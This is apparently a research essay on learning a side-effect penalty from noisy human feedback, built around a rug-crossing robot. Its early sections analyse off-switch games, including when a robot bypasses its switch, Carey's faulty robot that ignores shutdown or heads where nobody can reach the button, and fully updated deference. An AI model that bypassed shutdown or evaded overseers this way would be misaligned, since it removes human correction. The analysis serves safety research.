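In the rug example, this evidence can put an upper limit on the penalty. If a perfectly rational person lets the robot cross when the only alternative is to stop it, w is at most 4. In the off-or-continue model, one crossing without a press exactly cancels the effect of one press on the odds between w = 3 and w = 5, so the robot can recover from a press made in panic.

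But the absence of a press is evidence only if someone was watching and could reach the switch. At β = 5, a robot that assumes constant attention puts the probability of no press at 0.993 if w = 3 and 0.007 if w = 5. If the person watches only one crossing in ten, the correct probabilities are 0.999 and 0.90, so the absence of a press barely helps distinguish the two values of w. A robot that cleans at night but assumes someone is always watching will soon be certain that nobody minds it crossing the rug.

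### When the robot has reason to leave the switch alone

The analysis so far assumes that the robot cannot interfere with its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot that wants what the person wants would leave the switch usable. In their game, the robot can act immediately, bypassing the switch, announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it, or switch itself off.

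Let U be the value of going ahead compared with standing still, which is 4 − w for the rug. Acting at once gives the robot the average of U over its beliefs. Waiting gives it only the part of that average in which the person lets it continue. The difference between the two is the part in which the person presses:

value of waiting − value of acting = −P(press) × (average U after a press)

Waiting is therefore better than acting exactly when a press would make the robot expect U to be negative. The robot computes this expectation from the same likelihood it uses to learn w, so the β it assumes affects both what it learns from the switch and whether it has reason to keep the switch. Waiting is also better than switching itself off only if the robot expects U to be positive when nobody presses.

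In the simplest case, the robot thinks w is 3 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so U is either 1 or −1. The person makes the right decision with probability r = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). After a press, the odds of 3 against 5 are p(1 − r) to (1 − p)r. If the robot is inclined to cross, with p above one half, a press changes its mind only when r is greater than p, which means

β > ln(p / (1 − p))

The robot defers if it considers the person more reliable than its own estimate. If it is 80% sure that crossing is right, it defers only when the person's β is above 1.4. This threshold rises to 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

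Assuming a low β protects the estimate of w from a panicked press, but it also removes the robot's reason to leave the switch alone, a drawback that did not appear when the robot was only learning. Suppose the robot is 80% sure its action is good and the person's true β is 2, so they decide correctly 88% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.68 on average and acting at once is worth 0.60. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, it values waiting at only 0.42 and bypasses the switch. If it assumes β = 0, a press carries no information, and the robot never prefers to wait.

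The loss is smaller when a mistake would be serious, because a noisy-rational person rarely gets serious decisions wrong. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the rug is an heirloom with w = 12, and that otherwise w = 3. If the rug is an heirloom, the person would stop the robot 98% of the time, even at β = 0.5. The expected value of waiting is 0.55, compared with 0.10 for acting at once. This assumes that people are more careful when more is at stake.

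Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version for a perfectly rational person. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then, as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out, the robot gains nothing from it. For a noisy person and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is better than the next best option by

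σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope measures how much more often the person lets the robot continue as U rises, so the first term increases with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is at stake. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. (Their β scale is reversed, with 0 for a perfectly rational person.) They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

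Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of normal beliefs and noisy-rational choice. They find that the robot can decide whether to wait using five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if it is good, its average harm if it is bad, and the probabilities that the person decides correctly when it is good and when it is bad. So the robot can make this decision without the noisy-choice formula, but it still needs an estimate of the person's reliability.

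### Learning from other feedback weakens the reason to wait

Designers could make the robot very uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies chooses worse actions, especially when it has many to choose from.

The uncertainty also shrinks as the robot learns. In the original game, the switch is the only source of information about what the person wants, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. A robot that also receives comparisons and demonstrations could learn enough from them to lose its reason to defer to the switch. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this as an obstacle to basing deference on uncertainty, because the AI might do better by learning its goal from observing people and then have no reason to defer.

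With the rug, this can happen quickly. If the robot starts at even odds between w = 3 and w = 5, and the person compares crossing the rug with a detour that lowers the reward by 4, each answer in favor of the rug multiplies the odds of w = 3 by 7.4 at β = 2. After two such answers, the robot assigns a 98% probability to w = 3. It would then wait only for a person whose β at the switch is above 4, so it no longer has a reason to wait if their β there is also 2.

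Ignoring the switch at that point is the right decision if the robot's model is correct. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a robot that receives orders. If the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want from their orders and acts on that does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

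### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out something the person cares about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made a robot more obedient and did little harm. Side effects are easy to leave out of a model. If the model has no variable for the rug, no value of w can explain the press, and the robot will treat the press as noise.

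One suggested check is to have the robot obey for a trial period, such as the first ten orders, and record how often its own estimate after a single order would have led it to obey anyway. If that happens too rarely, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot with a one in ten chance of a programming error that puts a wrong sign in its reward function. In the rug example, such an error would change the reward for crossing from 4 − w to 4 + w. Every possible penalty would then make crossing look good, so no press could change the robot's decision to cross. In Carey's game, a faulty robot ignores the shutdown command and causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which outweighs anything the person could gain in the rest. He argues that a shutdown button is for cases in which everything else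 has failed, including the robot's beliefs about what people want.

Even a correct model and a perfectly rational person are not enough if the robot knows something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works on only one of two versions of an operating system, the old or the new. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which one is running.

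| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | 3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on the new version, which earns 1 on average. The pair earns 1.75 on average if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, since the worst outcome of running it is a loss of 1. Giving the user more information does not always help, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which it makes the assistant defer less. A robot with freshly cleaned wheels is in a similar position if its owner thinks they are still muddy.

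One response is to make the robot stop on command regardless of what it believes about w. In Carey's game, requiring the robot to obey the shutdown command whatever it has learned makes the average result positive again, at 0.9. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise gives safety its own objectives, which take priority over the task reward. The rug robot would then have to obey a press, and could also use it as evidence about the penalty. A wrong β could still distort its estimate of w, but wouldn't give it a reason to ignore the press. But hard-coded obedience only helps if someone can give the command, and Carey shows that a faulty robot that knows it must obey will take a route where nobody can reach the button, if there is one.

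## How a wrong rationality level distorts the learned penalty

A robot that assumes the wrong β can learn the wrong penalty even if people answer its questions thousands of times. With only a few answers, a robot that assumes people are very reliable will also give too much weight to a single mistake. The usual advice is to underestimate β when in doubt. This reduces the effect of mistakes, but it can make the error that remains after many answers much larger.

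### An error that more answers cannot fix

Suppose the robot asks the same question many times: should it take the detour, which lowers the reward by c, or cross the rug? Let β* be the person's true rationality level and β̂ the value that the robot assumes. The share of answers in favor of the detour settles at 1 / (1 + exp(−β*(w − c))). The robot looks for the penalty ŵ that predicts this share, but it uses β̂ in the formula:

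1 / (1 + exp(−β̂(ŵ − c))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*(w − c)))

The two sides are equal only if β̂(ŵ − c) = β*(w − c), which gives

ŵ = c + (β*/β̂)(w − c)

The robot therefore estimates the difference between the penalty and the cost of the detour as β*/β̂ times its true value. With c = 2, w = 3 and β* = 0.5, the person picks the detour 62% of the time. If the robot assumes β̂ = 2, it treats the person as more reliable than they are, so it attributes their inconsistency to the two paths being almost equally good and estimates the penalty at 2.25. With β̂ = 0.1, the robot's model predicts nearly random choices unless one path is much better, so it takes a penalty of 7 to explain how often the person picks the detour.

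Both robots correctly take the detour in the room where the person answered. They make mistakes in other rooms, as the table shows for a robot that can also stay where it is and earn 0.

| Assumed β̂ | Learned penalty | Detour costs that lead to a wrong decision | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | Above 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3.25 | 3 to 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 3 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 |
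| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 to 3 | 0.75 |

If the detour reduces the reward by 2.5, the robot with β̂ = 2 crosses the rug and gets a reward of 1 instead of the 1.5 it would get by taking the detour. If someone blocks the detour, the robot with β̂ = 0.1 estimates the reward for crossing as 4 − 7 = −3 and does not move, although the true reward for crossing is 1.

Overestimating β cannot push the estimate below the detour cost, so the robot loses at most w − c = 1 here. The loss from underestimating β has no such limit. The regret in the first row is only 1 because the goal is worth 4. If the goal were worth 10, the robot would accept a detour costing 6 to prevent damage worth 3.

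### Too careful or too careless?

Underestimating β makes the robot more careful only when the true penalty is above the detour cost. Suppose the person now hardly minds dirty rugs, so w is 1 and they choose the rug 62% of the time. With β̂ = 2, the robot estimates the penalty at 1.75, which is too high. With β̂ = 0.1, it estimates −3, which would mean that the person likes wheel marks on the rug. A prior that excludes negative penalties would stop the estimate at 0, which is still too low.

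The direction of the error also depends on the kind of feedback. In the off-or-continue model of the off switch, the person is indifferent when w equals 4, the value of the goal, so 4 replaces c in the formula. With the original w = 3 and β* = 0.5, a robot that overestimates β at β̂ = 2 learns a penalty of 3.75 and is too careful. A robot that underestimates β at β̂ = 0.1 learns −1 and drives over every rug.

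The error depends on how far the true penalty lies from the point where the person would be indifferent. If a designer asks only about paths that take equal time, the task reward cancels out, c is 0, and the whole penalty is multiplied by β*/β̂, giving estimates of 0.75 and 15. Such questions isolate the damage to the rug, but they make the estimate very sensitive to β.

The formula covers one repeated question. With several different questions, there may be no single penalty that fits all the answers, so the robot learns the one that fits best overall. Suppose half the questions are about a detour that reduces the reward by 1 and half are about a detour that reduces it by 2. The person takes the first detour 73% of the time and the second 62% of the time. With β̂ = 2, the best-fitting penalty is 1.96, so the robot will cross the rug when the detour reduces the reward by 2, even though the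 person usually took the detour in that case.

### Why scale matters for a penalty

A wrong β does much less harm to the many methods that learn the whole reward from behavior, with no known task reward. If the robot assumes a β four times too high, it learns rewards four times too small, and the best path stays the same. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars.

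Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for demonstrations in which the person makes a noisy-rational choice of action at every step. Given unlimited data, a robot with the wrong β learns a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They first work out when two rewards rank policies identically. This happens only if one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change:

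- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding bonuses for moving between states that cancel out over a whole path
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average

Demonstrations leave the last two undetermined anyway, so the only new error from a wrong β is the multiplication.

Skalse and Abate show that β is the only part of the noisy-rational model that can be wrong without putting the ranking at risk. A model that assumes perfect demonstrations tolerates no error. The later *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the same result for β. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that β can be wrong by any amount, whereas the standard models tolerate no error in the discount factor.

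The ranking is also guaranteed only in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. If the effects of actions change, none of the standard models guarantees the right behavior, even with the correct β. A wrong β does not make this worse, because it only multiplies the reward by a positive number, which leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

A side-effect penalty does not have this protection. The proof applies only to a robot that can rescale the whole reward. The rug robot can change only w, because it already knows that the goal is worth 4 and that the detour subtracts 2. In the room with three paths, the total reward is 2 for the detour, 1.8 for clipping the corner of the rug and 1 for crossing it. At β* = 0.5, the person demonstrates these paths 40%, 36% and 24% of the time.

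A robot that assumes β̂ = 2 and learns all three rewards from scratch gets 0.5, 0.45 and 0.25, up to an added constant. These are a quarter of the true values and in the right order. A robot that learns only w cannot match the three percentages with any penalty. Its best fit is 2.3, which makes clipping the corner worth 2.15 and the detour 2. It therefore clips the corner, even though it saw the person choose the detour most often in the same room. The known task reward gives β a definite meaning, but it also stops the robot from offsetting a wrong β by rescaling all the rewards, so the error leads to wrong decisions.

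The size of the penalty determines how much reward the robot will give up to protect the rug. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds a term to an agent's reward for leaving others able to act, and describes the weight on this term as a "budget" of negative reward that the agent will accept. The rug robot's budget is ŵ, so it takes a detour only if doing so loses less reward than ŵ.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, where they inferred people's preferences from the state of a room. They multiplied a specified task reward by a weight λ, added it to the inferred reward, and tuned λ for their own method and for the methods they compared it with. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. Two of the other methods penalized using up a battery as a side effect, so they succeeded only if the weight on that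 penalty was small, even when the task reward included keeping the train running.

Tuning λ can also make up for much of the error from a wrong β, because multiplying the task reward by 4 has the same effect on decisions as dividing the penalty by 4. But whoever tunes λ has to be able to tell good behavior from bad in the test rooms, and a designer who already knows how long a detour is justified to keep a rug clean has little need to learn the penalty.

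### One slip with a robot that expects none

The bias formula applies after many answers, but with few answers the main danger is overconfidence. Suppose the robot considers penalties of 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, and the person chooses the rug by mistake. If the robot correctly assumes β = 0.5, the probability it gives the true penalty, 3, falls from 0.33 to 0.25. That probability falls to 0.08 if the robot assumes β̂ = 2, and to 0.004 if it assumes β̂ = 5.

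A few more answers may not correct this. At β* = 0.5, there is a 28% chance that at least three of five answers favor the rug. If exactly three do, the robot with the correct β still gives the true penalty a probability of 0.24. The robot with β̂ = 2 gives it only 0.03, and gives 0.74 to a penalty of 2, which would make the rug and the detour equally good. It treats the mixed answers as a sign that the human is indifferent, which is also why its estimate stays near 2 in the long run.

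Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating β seems to do more harm than underestimating it. The proofs have gaps that matter for learning a penalty.

According to the first proposition, if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β̂, which means that no other reward makes the person's choice more probable. If this were true, underestimating β would be harmless with reliable people. But the proof has two errors. It uses exp(β̂ × reward of the chosen option) as the likelihood, omitting the division by a sum over all the options, which also depends on the reward. It also relies on the true reward maximizing this exponential, which is not guaranteed, because an option can be the best one under the true reward and still have a higher value under some other reward.

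The rug choice is a counterexample. A perfect chooser takes the detour, which lowers the reward by 2. With β̂ = 2, the probability of this choice is 0.88 if w is 3, the true value, and 0.998 if w is 5. A penalty of 5 therefore fits the choice better than the true penalty, and a penalty of 50 fits better still. If the robot repeats the question and the person takes the detour every time, the estimate rises to the largest penalty the robot considers.

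According to the second proposition, the robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases. The proof covers only β̂ = 0 and the limit as β̂ goes to infinity. Between these, confidence can fall as well as rise. Suppose the only candidate penalties are 3 and 5, the robot initially considers them equally likely, and the person takes the detour, which reduces reward by 2. At β̂ = 0.5, the robot gives the higher penalty a probability of 0.57. At β̂ = 5, the probability is back at 0.50, because a very reliable person would take the detour under either penalty.

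The third proposition states that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β̂ increases. The proof shows only that the likelihood stays below exp(−β̂ × the reward lost by the mistake), which decreases exponentially. The likelihood itself can rise first. For example, if three options have rewards of 0, 2 and 3 and the person picks the 2, the likelihood is 0.333 at β̂ = 0, rises to 0.346 at β̂ = 0.23, and then falls, reaching 0.12 at β̂ = 2.

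The rise is small with three options, but it can be large for demonstrations, where the person has many bad paths to avoid. With 98 paths worth 0, one worth 2 and one worth 3, the likelihood of demonstrating the path worth 2 rises from 0.01 at β̂ = 0 to 0.10 at β̂ = 1.76. Someone who finds the second-best of a hundred paths is probably quite reliable, and a robot that assumes a very low β misses most of what it could learn from the demonstration.

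In a comparison, the third proposition is correct as stated, because there is only one better option. The probability that a person with w = 3 chooses the rug falls steadily as β̂ increases. The warning about overconfidence therefore holds for the rug question, but the claim that underestimating β does little harm fails.

### What happened in simulations

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, with a goal in one corner. Each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The reward assigned a number to each color, and the robot chose among 1,000 candidate rewards, all scaled to the same overall size. A simulated noisy-rational person gave the robot five demonstrations, five comparisons or five stops.

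The researchers compared three robots: one with β fixed at 1, one given the true value, and one using a value fitted to earlier feedback on known rewards. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible behavior and 1 is random behavior.

| The simulated person | Robot assuming β = 1 | Robot with fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| Much noisier than β = 1 | Clearly higher regret than with the true β | About the same regret as with the true β |
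| More reliable than β = 1 | About the same regret as with the true β | About the same regret as with the true β |

The pattern was similar for all three feedback types. In another test, the simulated people giving demonstrations were also short-sighted, a systematic bias that no value of β describes exactly. Lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the first robot closer to the other two, and raising it to 5 made its results worse. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer without a good estimate of β should guess too low rather than too high.

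In one exception, the first robot's regret stayed low when it underestimated β, but the numbers it learned for the four colors were further from the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this is because adding a constant to a reward can change all its values without changing behavior. They also averaged over the candidate rewards to get their estimate, which may have contributed. When a robot with a low β̂ remains unsure, candidates that point in different directions partly cancel out, so the average is too small but can still point in the right direction.

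The error was harmless for these robots because they learned the whole reward. A robot that adds a learned penalty to a known task reward needs the right numbers, so the exception is more relevant to side effects than the main result is. The candidates were also all the same size, so no robot could settle on one several times too large, and the experiment could not produce the equivalent of a rug penalty of 7.

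*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a test closer to the rug problem, because its method adds a learned correction to a reward written by a designer. The robot finds its best behavior under the current reward, and a person compares that behavior with a reference behavior. The robot then adjusts the correction, mostly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeats the process.

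The robot always assumed β̂ = 1. In a small grid world, it did no worse when the simulated person's true β was about 0.9, but it did worse when β was 0.5. A person who picks the better of two paths 90% of the time at β = 1 picks it only 75% of the time at β = 0.5. Noisier answers would probably have slowed down a robot with the correct β too, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the wrong assumption. The researchers did not test people more reliable than the robot assumed, for whom the bias formula predicts corrections that are too large.

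Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested assumed values of β that were too high and too low. They chose four values that produced behavior ranging from random to optimal in grid worlds, and trained their method with every combination of true and assumed value. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probability that the demonstrator and the trained robot gave to the best action.

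With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. Overall, assuming a slightly low β worked better than assuming one that was too high. These results support the advice to underestimate β, but only slightly. However, the method again learned the whole reward rather than only a penalty. It also started from a prior that made very large rewards unlikely, which limits the harm from a low β̂ while data are scarce.

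### When to underestimate

A prior can reconcile the advice with the bias formula. Suppose the true rug penalty is still 3, but the robot initially believes it is around 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The person with β* = 0.5 takes the detour in 62% of their answers. The most probable penalty then depends on the number of answers as follows.

| Number of answers | β̂ = 0.1 | β̂ = 0.5 (correct) | β̂ = 2 |
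|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.23 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.52 | 2.98 | 2.25 |
| No limit | 7 | 3 | 2.25 |

With 10 answers, the robot that underestimates β has hardly moved from its prior, which is reasonably cautious if the prior is sensible. With 100 answers, it has the best estimate of the three, but only because the prior's downward pull and the wrong β's upward push happen to offset each other. With 1,000 answers, its estimate is far too high. Experiments with only a few demonstrations or comparisons correspond to the top of this table, so they can make underestimation look safer than it would be for a robot that collects feedback for months.

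Underestimating β is therefore reasonable if there is little feedback and a good prior, or if the robot learns the whole reward and its scale does not matter. With a lot of feedback about a penalty, a low β̂ is as much a mistake as a high one, and the estimated penalty can end up further from the truth. Underestimating β also gives the robot less reason to let people switch it off, because it treats them as unreliable.

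A low β̂ is appealing largely because it makes the robot give each answer less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β to give less weight to answers that a language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias. When the robot is learning a penalty, though, lowering β also changes what it infers from the answers, because a 62% majority implies a larger difference between the paths if the person is less reliable. A designer who only wants the robot to be less confident can keep the best available β̂ and raise each answer's likelihood to a power below 1, so that it counts as a fraction of an answer. If each answer counts as a tenth, 1,000 answers at β̂ = 0.5 give an estimate of 2.86, the same as 100 full answers, and the estimate still approaches 3 as answers accumulate.

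To protect the rug, it is better to raise the penalty directly than to lower β̂. Lowering β̂ raises the learned penalty only when the true penalty is above the point of indifference, and confirming that requires knowing the true penalty.

The robot can also reduce the error by choosing its questions well. If half the questions are about a detour that costs 2 and half about one that costs 4, the errors cancel and the best estimate is 3 for any β̂ above 0. They cancel completely only because 3 is midway between the two costs. With detours that cost 2 and 5, the estimate is 2.97 at β̂ = 2 but 1.3 at β̂ = 0.1, which is still much closer to the truth than 7. Asking about different detours also gives the robot information about β, because a less reliable person's answers shift more slowly from the detour to the rug as the detour gets longer.

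## Estimating the rationality level of each feedback type

The most direct way to measure someone's reliability is to ask them for feedback on a task whose reward the robot already knows. If such a test isn't possible, the robot can estimate β and the penalty together from ordinary feedback. This requires a few assumptions about the person, some of which that feedback can't confirm.

### Calibration on a known reward

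To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues tell the person a reward, such as the number of points for each color of tile, and ask them to give feedback as if that reward were their own. They collect demonstrations, comparisons or stops, and for each feedback type they choose the β that makes the person's choices most probable. The reward and the options are known, so β is the only unknown in the noisy-choice formula. At the best β, the average reward the formula predicts equals the average reward the person's choices earned.

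Suppose a designer tells someone that the rug penalty is 3 and asks them 20 times to choose between the detour, worth 2, and the rug, worth 1. The best-fitting β is 0.41 if the person takes the detour 12 times and 0.62 if they take it 13 times. If the true β is 0.5, there is a nearly one in five chance that the person takes the detour ten times or fewer, which would lead the robot to conclude that they choose at random.

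The designer can choose any calibration reward, so they can get a more precise estimate by increasing the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the two paths differ by 3 and the same person takes the detour 82% of the time. A difference of one answer now changes the estimate only from 0.46 to 0.58, and the standard error over 20 answers falls from 0.46 to 0.19. A much larger penalty is counterproductive. With a penalty of 7, the person has a one in five chance of making no mistakes in 20 answers, in which case the best-fitting β is infinite.

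Even a standard error of 0.19 in β̂ noticeably affects the estimated penalty. If the robot later asks only about a detour that costs 2, it estimates the penalty at 3.6 when β̂ is 0.31 and at 2.7 when β̂ is 0.69.

In their simulations, Ghosal and colleagues used four randomly chosen calibration rewards and collected five pieces of feedback for each, so 20 per feedback type. The mean error in β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. An error of 0.05 hardly matters if β is 1, but it is half the true value if β is 0.1, the level of the simulated demonstrations in another of their tests. The simulated people followed the noisy-choice formula exactly, so these errors come only from the small sample.

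The larger problem with real people is that a level measured on a reward they were assigned may not apply to their own. A person who has to remember that blue tiles are worth −3 may make mistakes they would not make about their own rug. They may also take less care, because nothing they own is at risk. Ghosal and colleagues describe this kind of calibration as trying to "incept" a reward into someone's head, and note that it has worked in a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere.

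### A user study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues tested their procedure on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions in turn, on the same kind of 10-by-10 colored grid as in the simulations, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. Reaching the goal within 25 steps earned 250 points, which always made reaching it worthwhile, but the shortest route was not always the best.

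The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys while the grid moved at six steps per second, and if they pressed nothing, their marker kept sliding in its last direction. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, a picture of both paths, and a count of each path's steps on each color.

To test the method, the researchers held out one reward at a time, fitted β to the feedback on the other four, and used that value to infer the fifth. This gave 35 trials, five per person. They compared the resulting regret with that of a robot that assumed β = 1.

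| Feedback | p-value, fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Both, with the robot choosing what to ask for | 0.0001 |

Fitting β reduced regret when the robot learned from demonstrations, and reduced it more when the robot chose its own queries. It made no significant difference for comparisons. Participants answered those almost perfectly, so there was little noise to model.

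The study is too small to provide strong evidence. If the tests treated the 35 trials as independent, as the error bars do, the p-values are probably too low, because five trials from one person tend to resemble each other. Everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before the first comparison, so practice with the rewards could explain part of the difference between the two feedback types. Participants' pay did not depend on their scores. The screen also showed them all five rewards, including the one the robot had to infer, so the study does not test whether calibration carries over to people's own preferences.

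β = 1 is also a weak baseline, because the value 1 is arbitrary and its meaning depends on the units of the reward. A single β fitted to all of a person's feedback would have been a stronger baseline. Without that comparison, the study supports fitting β but doesn't show how much a robot gains from a separate β for each type of feedback.

### Estimating β and the penalty together

A robot that can't calibrate can treat β as a second unknown. It keeps probabilities over pairs of w and β and updates them with each piece of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues mention a variant in which the robot fits β while averaging over all the rewards it considers possible. Whether either approach works depends on what the feedback can determine.

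Taking logarithms makes this easier to see. If P is the probability of the detour, the noisy-choice formula becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(w − c)

The left side is the log-odds of the detour, which the robot can estimate by counting answers. One pair of paths again determines only the product on the right. If the paths take equally long, c is 0, so a person who picks the clean path in 82% of comparisons has a βw of 1.5.

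With a second type of feedback, the robot can also estimate the ratio between the two β values. Suppose the same person, steering with a joystick between the same two paths, takes the clean one 68% of the time. The log-odds are now 0.75, half the value for comparisons, so the person's β for demonstrations is also half as large. The robot still can't tell whether the β values are 0.5 and 0.25 with a penalty of 3, or 0.25 and 0.125 with a penalty of 6. It can estimate the ratio only because both types of feedback are about the same rug. If the comparisons were about rugs and the demonstrations about vases, the robot couldn't tell which type is noisier.

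The known task cost supplies the missing unit. Suppose the person takes a detour that costs 2 in 62% of cases and one that costs 4 in 38%. The log-odds are about 0.5 and −0.5, which gives two equations:

β(w − 2) = 0.5

β(w − 4) = −0.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2β = 1, so β is 0.5 and w is 3. Plotted against the detour's cost, the log-odds form a straight line with slope −β that crosses zero where the cost equals the penalty.

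Once w is known, one observed rate is enough to estimate β for each further feedback type. For example, if the person switches the robot off in 12% of crossings, the off-or-continue model gives a β of 2 for off-switch feedback. If w were unknown, a penalty of 2 and a β of 1 would fit the 12% equally well.

The costs should lie on both sides of the penalty. With 100 answers at a cost of 2 and 100 at a cost of 4, the standard error of w is about 0.29, no worse than if β were known. With costs of 1 and 2, both below the penalty, the standard error is about 0.94, compared with 0.30 if β were known. This is because the robot has to extend the line beyond its data, where a small error in the slope moves the crossing point a long way.

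Two recent papers on language models rely on similar fixed reference points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone do not determine both the average reward of a response and the spread around it. Adding two questions, each about whether a response exceeds a known threshold, determines both. The two thresholds correspond to the two detour costs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recovers the scale of a reward by subtracting fixed margins from reward differences, provided all the comparisons share the same scale.

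Other methods fix the unit by convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rewards of many items together with a β for each crowdworker who compares them. The usual check on crowdworkers, a set of questions with known answers, is a form of calibration, but such questions cost money and are often unavailable. The method instead alternates between estimating the workers' β values from the current rewards and estimating the rewards from the current β values. After each round, it rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts the β values to match. On real and simulated data, the method still performed well when many workers answered at random or deliberately gave wrong answers.

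Rescaling is harmless when ranking items, but not when the robot subtracts the penalty from a known task reward. The method also estimates each worker's reliability partly from how well they agree with the others, so if most workers overlook wheel marks, the few who notice them will appear unreliable.

A low estimate of β can also come from a gap in the robot's model rather than from the person. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates β and the reward together so that a robot can detect when its model can't explain the person's input. In one example, someone keeps pushing a robot arm down to carry a cup closer to the table, but the robot's model has no variable for height above the table. No reward in the model can explain the pushes, so the estimate of β falls.

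The robot should then learn less from the pushes, whether the person is clumsy or the model is incomplete. For side effects, though, a designer needs to know which it is. Calibration can help because the robot knows everything that matters under the calibration reward. If someone's pushes are reliable in calibration but seem random in the living room, the model probably lacks something that matters there. Bobu and colleagues warn that the signal can fail when a wrong explanation in a rich model fits well enough, and that the robot may then need much more varied feedback to detect the error.

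### How economists pool surveys and real trips

Transport economists have dealt with the same problem since about 1990. They can observe the trips people take, but they can't observe trips on a train service that doesn't exist yet, and on real routes price and travel time tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a survey they can ask about any service at any price, but people may answer carelessly when no money is at stake. The two sources contain different amounts of noise, so pooling the data without accounting for this would distort the result.

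In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada pool data on real trips with survey answers, using a separate scale for each. They studied a route in Japan where travelers could take a train, a bus or a car, and asked what people would do if the operator ran more of its high-grade trains. They model both the trips and the answers with the noisy-choice formula, using the same weights on time and price, but multiply all the weights by a factor μ for the survey answers. If survey answers are noisier than real trips, μ is below 1. They choose the weights and μ that maximize the product of the two data sets' likelihoods.

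In the rug example's terms, μ is the β of surveys divided by the β of real trips. The economists could not have separated μ from the weights using survey data alone. They estimated μ at 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so there was no sign that people answered the survey more carelessly than they chose their trips. This is a reason not to guess in advance which kind of feedback is noisier.

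Pooling assumes that both sources reflect the same preferences, and the study's own results cast doubt on this. For business travelers, real trips implied that an hour on the train or bus was worth about 1,500 yen, the survey implied 400, and the pooled model gave 560. These estimates are imprecise, but the pooled model also fits the data significantly worse than two separate models. A likelihood-ratio test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.003, though this is rough because many travelers answered several survey questions. Adjusting μ can't fix this mismatch because μ changes all the weights by the same factor.

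A robot should run the same check before it pools its feedback. It can estimate w separately from comparisons and from demonstrations, using several detour costs for each. If comparisons give 3 and demonstrations give 1.5, with small standard errors, the two feedback types differ in more than noise.

Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, describe adjusting for scale as popular when economists combine surveys with observed choices.

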